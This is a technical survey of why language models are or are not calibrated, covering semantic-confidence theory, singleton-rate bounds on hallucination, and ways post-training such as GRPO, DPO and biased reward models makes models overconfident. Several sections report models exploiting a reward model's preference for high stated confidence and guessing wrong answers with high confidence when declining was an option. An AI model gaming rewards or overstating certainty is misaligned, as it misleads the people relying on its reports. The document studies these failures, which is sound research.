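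In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to answers in free text. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The researchers use a grouping function that assigns every possible string to an answer, so all three count as Paris. If 35 of 50 sampled responses fall into the Paris group, the model's semantic confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if its largest group matches the reference answer. The theory allows any grouping function, and a model may be calibrated under one but not another.

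Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when a particular type of adjustment cannot reduce its loss. The adjustment picks a multiplier for each level of semantic confidence, multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by it, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Lowering the confidence from 70% to 60% takes a multiplier of about .643, which reduces the largest group's probability from .70 to .45. The other answers stay at .30, and rescaling gives .60 and .40. Different wordings of the same answer keep their relative probabilities, so the change in loss depends only on the group's total probability. If the group is right 60% of the time, the adjustment reduces the loss by .023, as in the simpler example.

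The proof depends on how the loss changes as the multiplier moves away from 1. Near 1, the average loss at a given confidence level changes with the multiplier's logarithm at a rate equal to confidence minus accuracy. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small adjustment in the right direction reduces the loss. If they are equal, the loss is flat at a multiplier of 1. The loss curve bends upward everywhere, so this flat point is its minimum and no adjustment of any size reduces the loss.

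It is less clear that a language model could learn to make this adjustment. An ordinary classifier outputs its confidence directly, so changing the number is easy. A language model writes one token at a time and never outputs its semantic confidence. To give fewer answers that mean Paris, it has to change its token probabilities from the first word onward. For the change from 70% to 60%, the rule is

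new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − 0.357g)

where g is the chance that the response will end up in the Paris group if it continues with that token. Suppose "Paris" as the first token makes a Paris answer certain, "Rome" rules it out, and "The" leaves the chance at 70%. After rescaling, "Paris" becomes 14% less likely, "Rome" becomes a third more likely, and "The" stays the same. If the response does start with "The", the correction comes later, when the sentence reaches the name of the city.

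To apply this rule, the model needs a usable estimate of g at every step, including before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given those estimates, a small circuit can compute the new token probabilities from the old ones. They therefore predict that a base model will have calibrated semantic confidence on questions where it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. For example, it must be able to predict that 70% of its responses will mean Paris, but not whether Paris is correct.

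| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Semantic confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment to the largest group's probability would reduce the loss | Proved |
| Text prediction leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers before writing | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit could express the adjustment |

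The complete argument is therefore a conjecture, and it covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Full calibration, which concerns the probabilities of all possible answers at once, would require a much larger set of adjustments, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model could not learn them all efficiently from samples. So even if the conjecture is right, it gives no assurance to someone who uses a base model's 10% figure to rule out a diagnosis.

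A researcher can test the prediction's condition without an answer key, because whether a model can predict its own answers depends only on the questions and the model.

### Tests on open-ended questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, using base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. There were four sets of questions:

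- GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level math problems
- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions
- SimpleQA, which has factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 responses to each question. Every prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for math only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer (chain-of-thought). A program could usually extract and compare the final answers for math, and another language model grouped the rest of the responses by meaning. They then measured calibration with SmoothECE, using a fixed width of .05.

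Nearly all of the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a short phrase or a full sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities that models assigned to answer letters on multiple-choice questions. Size may help a model handle the lettered format more than it helps calibration in general, though neither group tested this directly.

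On both sets of math problems, base models that used chain-of-thought reasoning before answering were poorly calibrated and consistently underconfident. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the poor calibration.

The underconfidence comes from comparing the size of the largest group with how often that group is right. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the correct answer of 72, while the other 20 contain slips and end at different numbers. The largest group has 60% of the samples, so the semantic confidence is 60%. If most problems look like this, the most common answer is right nearly every time, and 60% is about 40 points too low for that answer, though it is still a fair estimate of how often a single sampled response is right.

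Text prediction doesn't correct this gap because the model would have to predict its final answer before doing the reasoning. In the example, reducing the loss would mean making every chain that leads to 72 more likely, starting from the first token. But on a hard problem, the model usually can't tell what answer a chain will reach until it has worked through it. Reasoning is useful because it reaches answers the model could not have produced immediately, and the condition for calibration fails in those same cases.

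To test the condition more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model, on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They sampled each model 50 times on each GSM8K training question, reduced the responses to their final answers, and trained the adapter to produce those answers from the question alone. For chain-of-thought, the adapter had to produce the final answer without the reasoning that led to it. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured how much higher the adapter's log loss was than the lowest possible loss, given the randomness in the model's answers.

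Five models and three response styles gave 15 results. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter could predict its answers well. The chain-of-thought cases had both large prediction gaps and high calibration error. So did the smallest model when it answered in full sentences, an exception to the general finding that base models giving direct answers are calibrated at every size.

This supports the theory, but the test is small and covers only one set of questions. Most of the badly calibrated cases involved chain-of-thought, so some other effect of reasoning could explain much of the correlation. The full-sentence exception is perhaps more informative, because it involved no chain-of-thought and both the condition and the calibration still failed.

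### Training by example and by preference

The theory applies to any stage of training that uses log loss on text, which includes training on example answers but generally not preference training or reinforcement learning. The proof that calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality assumes a proper scoring rule, and these later stages usually optimize something else. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after these stages, though it doesn't rule it out.

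Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it. One was trained on example answers, and the other was trained both on example answers and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On direct answers in full sentences, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The comparison is useful because it separates two training stages that developers often combine, but it covers only one family of small models.

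Across the wider set of experiments, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. Post-trained models that used chain-of-thought before answering were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the competition-level ones.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite effect of post-training. It compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes using three methods of estimating confidence. The post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC with all three. Nakkiran and colleagues also included both base and post-trained Qwen3 models, so the choice of model family probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but the different ways of measuring confidence may.

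### Dependence on the training text

Nakkiran and colleagues found base models that were calibrated on several sets of questions at once, which calibration on the training text as a whole doesn't guarantee. They explain this with multicalibration, or calibration within each of many groups. If a model can easily tell trivia from math, lowering its confidence on trivia questions is also easy to learn, and training should already have made that adjustment if it improved predictions. By the same reasoning, a model could remain miscalibrated on a group of questions it cannot easily recognize.

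Text prediction also trains a model to match what people write, even when it is false. Suppose people give the same wrong answer to a question in 80% of the passages that answer it. A model that matched the text perfectly would give that wrong answer with 80% confidence. On a test made up entirely of such questions, the model would be badly overconfident.

For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which they did not include in their experiments. Kadavath and colleagues had found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the options with letters. The two positions may be compatible, because a lettered question resembles an exam question, and in the training text, exam questions probably come with correct answers more often than casual discussions of the same subject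 do.

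## Why a calibrated model still guesses about facts it saw once

A model that matches its training text will repeat the misconceptions in it. But it would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the text were true, because some facts appear too rarely for the model to learn them by predicting text.

The capital of France appears many times in any large body of text, and language models rarely get it wrong. An ordinary person's birthday may appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

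Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has learned how numbers work can get the inequality right without having seen it, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from a rule. Their argument covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can decline to answer.

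### Estimating what the training text left out

We can estimate how often the birthdays missing from a training set would come up, even though nobody can list them. The method is to count the items that appear exactly once and divide by the size of the sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and Kalai and colleagues credit it to Alan Turing.

To see why this works, suppose that a share p of all birthday statements concern a particular person, and that a training set contains N such statements. The chance that the training set omits this person and the next statement is about them is

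p(1 − p)^N

The person's expected contribution to the share of statements that appear once is

p(1 − p)^(N−1)

For anyone rarely mentioned, these are almost equal. Added up over everyone, they differ by at most 1/N.

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, which Kalai and Vempala call monofacts, divided by the total number of statements. If a training set has 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%. About 20% of further statements from the same source would give the birthday of someone whose birthday is not in the training set.

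More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the dataset gets. Developers also remove duplicate passages from training text, which probably raises the fraction of facts that appear only once.

### What text prediction teaches about an unseen birthday

A model trained to predict text can't learn a birthday it never sees, but it can learn how uncertain to be about it. Unfamiliar people's birthdays fall throughout the year, so the model gets the best log score by spreading its probability evenly across the dates. Each date then gets a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%, and is right about 0.3% of the time, so the model is calibrated. But when it writes an answer, it states one date without mentioning that the probability is only 0.3%.

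When a model doesn't know someone's birth date, declining to give one would be more truthful but could be a worse prediction of the text. If people nearly always follow "was born on" with a date, a good text predictor must do the same. Kalai and Vempala make the same point with an invented sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but almost every such sentence a model made up would be false.

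The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal calibrated model. It memorizes every birthday in the training text, including those it saw once. For anyone else, it declines as often as the text does and otherwise picks a date at random. If the text never declines and the singleton rate is 20%, this model gives a false date for about

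0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

of birthday questions. None of these errors concern the people it saw once. The singletons matter because they indicate how many people it never saw. A real network may also fail to remember some birthdays that it saw once, which would add to the errors.

### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound by showing that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. They turn the language model into a judge:

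1. Make a test set in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are true, and half are random false ones.
2. Accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and reject it otherwise.
3. Measure the share of the test set that this rule misjudges.

They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

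where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. It can accept a false statement, which the model writes with a probability above 1/E but which makes up only 1/(2E) of the test set. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the errors in writing as to the errors in judging. The judge can also reject true statements. If these make up 20% of real text, a calibrated model also puts about 20% of its output below the threshold. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for only a little of that 20%, and most of it must be false.

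The judge can do no better than chance on unseen birthdays because the training text contains no information about them. If the singleton rate is 20%, the judge gets about half of that 20% wrong, which is an error rate of about 10%. Doubling that gives a hallucination rate of about 20%.

The same inequality also covers errors that a better model could avoid. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Reasoning can't produce a birthday that isn't in the training text, though a model with a search tool could look it up.

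### The bound and its assumptions

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers per question. They also prove that some calibrated model comes close to this rate. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the two results give these figures:

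| Birthday statements in training | Lowest possible rate for a calibrated model | Rate that some calibrated model achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | at most 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | at most 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | at most 20.0% |

For capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound doesn't require any errors.

The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated, that each answer can be written only one way, that the training text has no errors, and that people ask about each subject as often as the text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination if facts have several wordings or the text contains errors. Patterns in the facts would reduce it, and Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch every day, whose next lunch a model could guess. Hallucination could be more or less frequent if people ask about some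 subjects more often than the text mentions them. Someone who asked only about celebrities would see far fewer false birthdays than someone who researched their own ancestors.

The original 2024 bound needed a similar assumption, that all unseen statements are on average equally probable. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version of the bound without this assumption becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

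A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most published articles appear in several places, such as journal sites and authors' CVs, yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because models store what they have seen imperfectly.

### Tests of the relation

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it, using 10,000 film records that each listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate below the singleton rate doesn't contradict the bound. The slope varied with the model and data, and Miao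 and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

They also trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on synthetic biographies. In one experiment with T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it wrote them more often and wrote facts it was unsure of less often. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40%, but accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, whereas it kept improving without the repetition. In the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while late repetition increased it.

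Miscalibration makes a lower hallucination rate possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a model that departs from the frequencies in its training text can generate either more or fewer false statements. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training example, increases hallucination, and it identifies miscalibration as a possible mechanism.

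Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied facts that are not arbitrary. They trained two open models to predict the formulas of materials, keeping the number of examples fixed and varying the share whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. When that share was larger, the models correctly predicted more of the materials added to a public database after their training data ended, even when the number of different combinations stayed the same. On other unseen materials from the same period as the training data, a larger share led one of the models to produce both more correct new formulas and more false ones.

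Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would almost never guess an unseen fact correctly. In chemistry, though, patterns make some unseen formulas more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being real, Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate that a model would make one discovery per hallucination on average. At 10%, it would make one for every nine hallucinations. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and singletons were no longer linked to discoveries.

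### Whether a truthful model must be miscalibrated

The bound also implies that, with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, a model that never hallucinates must have a miscalibration δ of at least about 18%. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that models trained to be helpful and truthful "should be poorly calibrated".

A model that memorized every birthday it saw and said "I don't know" about everyone else would never be wrong. But if people always give a date, 20% of real birthday statements concern someone the model doesn't know, and it would give those statements a probability of zero. It would therefore be terrible at predicting text, and training on text would push it toward guessing. The claim in the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* thus applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable and that later training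 can reduce it by making the model less calibrated.

The truthful model lacks calibration in the sense that how often it writes each statement doesn't match how often the statement occurs in real text. This is different from whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the tradeoff with OpenAI's diagrams of GPT-4 before and after post-training, but they acknowledge that those diagrams show calibration on a multiple-choice test. The diagrams are therefore only indirect evidence for the tradeoff.

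### How often to give an answer and how much to believe it

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to treating these two kinds of calibration as one. They name Kalai and Vempala among those who assume that a model should produce an answer as often as it believes the answer to be right. Suppose a model has two candidates for someone's birthday, with a 70% and a 30% chance of being correct. If it gives each date in proportion to its belief, it will be right on

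0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of such questions. If it always gives the more likely date, it will be right on 70%. A model that aims for accuracy should therefore produce the first date every time while believing it only 70%. Wagner and Abend call it a category error to read the resulting 100% as overconfidence. They recommend asking the model to state its probability instead.

How often people write something can also mislead a model, even when everything they write is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the color of yellow bananas.

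The objection refutes the idea that a truthful model must have miscalibrated beliefs. It doesn't refute the theorem, which describes models that reproduce the frequencies of text. Kalai and Vempala stress that predicting text and generating true statements are different goals. The model that answers "I don't know" about unseen birthdays could also, if asked, give any particular date a 0.3% chance of being right. It would then never hallucinate and its stated confidence would be calibrated, even though its δ was 20%. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each, and have no calibration error.

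Wagner and Abend's argument is strongest for models trained to give the best answer. They also criticize treating base models' output probabilities as confidence, but the evidence supports them less there. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that answer directly usually have calibrated semantic confidence, so how often they produce an answer is a useful measure of how much to believe it. Wagner and Abend concede that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, but argue that better training can fix this because the goal itself is sound.

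## How post-training makes models overconfident

Text prediction trains a model to give each answer about as often as it appears in text. Most post-training instead rewards answers that a grader accepts or that people prefer. This can push a model's confidence above its accuracy in several ways.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

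p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Declining earns a reward of 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A random date for an unknown birthday has an expected reward of 1/365, or about 0.003. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any set of beliefs about the answer. If there are finitely many possible responses and one of them is correct, at least one must have some chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of any abstention.

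The same reward makes a model's answers less varied. In the earlier example of two possible birthdays, with a 70% and a 30% chance of being correct, a model that gives the likelier date with probability q has an expected reward of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

When the likelier answer to a question is right 70% of the time, the expected reward keeps rising until the model gives that answer in all of its samples, whereas the log score used in text prediction is best when the model gives it in 70% of them. So a model that started at 70% learns to give the likelier answer every time, and its semantic confidence becomes 30 points too high.

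This reward also doesn't correct inaccurate stated confidence, because a right answer earns 1 whether the model adds "I'm 99% sure" or "I'm 40% sure". Developers can design rewards that do correct it.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

When a request has no answer key, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which learns from people's preferences between pairs of responses. If the reward model has a bias, the language model can learn to exploit it.

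Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models are biased toward high confidence. They took pairs of better and worse responses from the RewardBench test set and added a random confidence score to each response, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Given two copies of the same response with different scores, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data generally contains no explicit confidence levels, so reward models have little chance to learn when high confidence is justified.

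They also used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, to compare language models before and after preference training. The models used a broad range of the confidence scale before this training and mostly the top of it afterward, whether they were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

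For Llama3-8B, the ECE of stated confidence fell after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 combinations of question set and prompting style, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. Accuracy rose in all nine. On grade-school math with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from .44 to .26. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose much more.

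A variant of the experiment provides better evidence. Leng and colleagues kept the same reward model but added a request for stated confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the reward model scored confidence statements directly. On CommonsenseQA questions answered without reasoning, ECE rose from .17 under ordinary PPO to .22 and AUROC fell from .58 to .51, although accuracy was slightly higher. By the same calculation as before, average confidence was above 99%. With a reward model retrained to favor high confidence only on better responses, ECE fell to .12.

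### How preference training sharpens the output distribution

Preference training also changes how often a model gives each answer, even if nobody mentions confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) explains that reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate probability on the most preferred answers instead of matching the frequency of each possible answer.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for DPO, in which the implied reward of a response is

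reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability)

up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 2.7. A 70–30 split becomes 86–14, and a reward difference of 2β makes it about 95–5. The preferred answer is no more likely to be true than before.

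*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the overall effect of post-training on six open models. It used MMLU exam questions and took the token probabilities of the four options as the model's confidence in each. It tested the post-trained models both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that users normally see.

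| Model | Base: ECE | Post-trained, plain prompt: ECE | Post-trained, chat format: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .07 | .12 | .17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .06 | .08 | .11 |
| Qwen3 4B | .04 | .24 | .24 |
| Qwen3 30B | .04 | .11 | .14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .06 | .38 | .42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .10 | .22 | .25 |

Post-training raised ECE by 13 points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Accuracy rose slightly at both steps, so lost knowledge can't explain the increase. The Qwen3 figures conflict with *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, which used other measures of confidence and found lower ECE in post-trained Qwen3 models.

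These models had been through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which kind made them overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues' smaller comparison of Mistral-7B models suggests that preference training was the cause.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. They put the same answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. When it was in the model's turn, average confidence was higher by 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". This bias doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so it adds to overconfidence on wrong answers.

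### How GRPO distorts a proper score

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration if the training algorithm changes the scores before using them. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this problem in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
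2. A grader scores each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
5. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

The division in step 4 causes overconfidence when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group consists of two forecasts, 70% and 80%. Each forecast's reward is the log of the probability it gave to what happened. The table shows the result for the 80% forecast.

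| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the group average | +.067 | −.203 | −.014 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +.40 |

Without the division, the 80% forecast does worse on average, as it should, because it gains a little on the 70% of occasions when the event happens but loses three times as much on the others. With only two forecasts, the division makes every gain and loss the same size, so the higher forecast does better on average because the event usually happens. The same is true of 90% against 80%, and so on up to the highest forecast available.

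Larger groups keep some of the difference in size, but the bias has the same direction. Let r₁ and r₀ be a forecast's rewards if the event does or doesn't happen, μ₁ and μ₀ the average rewards in each case, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations within a group. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average result for a forecast is approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Once the forecasts cluster above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain. More extreme forecasts increase this difference and strengthen the bias. Without the division, the average is proportional to the forecast's true advantage.

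The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability of a "yes" outcome. GRPO drove the forecasts to 99% for categories above 50% and to 1% for those below, the most extreme values available. Removing the division reduced ECE from .239 to .002.

The second experiment trained the language model Qwen3-4B on real biological results to predict the probability that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. On genes held out from training, ECE was .292 with the division and .036 without it. Removing the division also improved AUROC from .69 to .72, but accuracy was about the same, at 67% and 68%, so developers who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

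PPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, was also well calibrated, with an ECE of .038 on the gene data. This suggests that the overconfidence Leng and colleagues observed came from the reward model, not from PPO itself. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarizes a broader claim by Xie and colleagues that reward-based methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, induce overconfidence. The PPO result limits that claim, since it shows that reinforcement learning can produce calibrated forecasts when the reward is proper and the algorithm is unbiased.

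The GRPO result applies to questions whose outcomes vary by chance. If a question has one fixed outcome, every forecast in the group is scored against it, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards mainly changes how much weight the question gets in training.

### Stated confidence in chat models, then and now

If post-training distorts how often a model gives each answer, asking the model for its confidence might work better. Tian and colleagues tested this in 2023 on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat, using trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Most of the companies didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers compared the models' stated confidence with semantic confidence, calculated from ten sampled answers to each question.

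Stated confidence was usually better calibrated. On trivia, asking for it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from .140 to .068 for ChatGPT and from .078 to .024 for GPT-4. Exceptions included both versions of Claude on science questions. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, often helped. On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE was .234 when it gave one guess and .065 when it gave four. Reasoning before answering did not help.

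The result no longer holds as a general rule. Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' own prompt on five newer open models and found an average ECE of .433 for stated confidence, compared with about .30 for token probability in each of three contexts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) in all six of their post-trained models. In the chat format, for example, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of .41 for stated percentages and .11 for P(True). However, they asked the models to rate all four options, three of which were wrong, whereas Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's own guesses. Kumaran and colleagues also found a lower ECE for token probability (.03 to .11) than for stated confidence (.16 to .27), but only after correcting the token probabilities with temperature scaling.

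Studies of leading commercial models in 2026 found large differences in stated confidence:

- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. Newer models were not always better calibrated.
- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that when OpenAI's model stated at least 90% confidence, it averaged about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across six companies' models, 72% of wrong answers in the buried condition came with more than 80% confidence.
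- *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that in five of six models, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. The test concerned guessing an author's age, which is an unusual task.

Models trained to reason at length may do somewhat better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy in reasoning models than in other chat models. The reasoning models also gave more varied numbers, with 61% of their figures being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the other chat models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found a slight improvement in reasoning models and no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in other post-trained models. But none of these results for commercial models compares stated confidence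 with token probability, so they don't settle whether Tian and colleagues' finding still applies to the newest ones.

### Selection by benchmarks

Developers compare models on public tests, called benchmarks, and use the scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. A benchmark that rewards guessing can therefore lead to models that guess, even if no model trains on its questions.

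Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine include the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, as well as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, declining to answer would probably score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response containing factual errors could score 5 or 6. Some less prominent benchmarks reward admitting uncertainty, but they have little influence on the headline scores.

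On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Of the questions each model tried to answer, o4-mini got 21% right and GPT-5-mini got 43% right. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy across all questions would still put o4-mini first.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce false answers. A model answers each question twice and declines to respond if the two answers are inconsistent. The table shows accuracy on SimpleQA alongside a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

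| Model | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: with check | Net score: normal | Net score: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | .43 | .52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | .05 | .28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | .02 | .21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | .07 | .14 |

The check improved every net score and reduced every accuracy score, so a developer who selected for accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much benchmark selection has contributed to overconfidence in released models, but selecting for accuracy clearly encourages it.

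### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that penalizes wrong answers but not declining. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This is the share of questions a model guessed wrongly on, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. The firm reported these rates in October and November 2026:

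| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate can fall substantially between models from the same developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis later removed some easy questions, in October, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

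The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. One model can therefore have a higher rate than another even if a smaller share of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model gets 660 of 1,000 questions right, gets 170 wrong and declines 170. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and about 20% of its answers are wrong. If another model gets 200 right, gets 200 wrong and declines 600, its hallucination rate is 25%, but half its answers are wrong.

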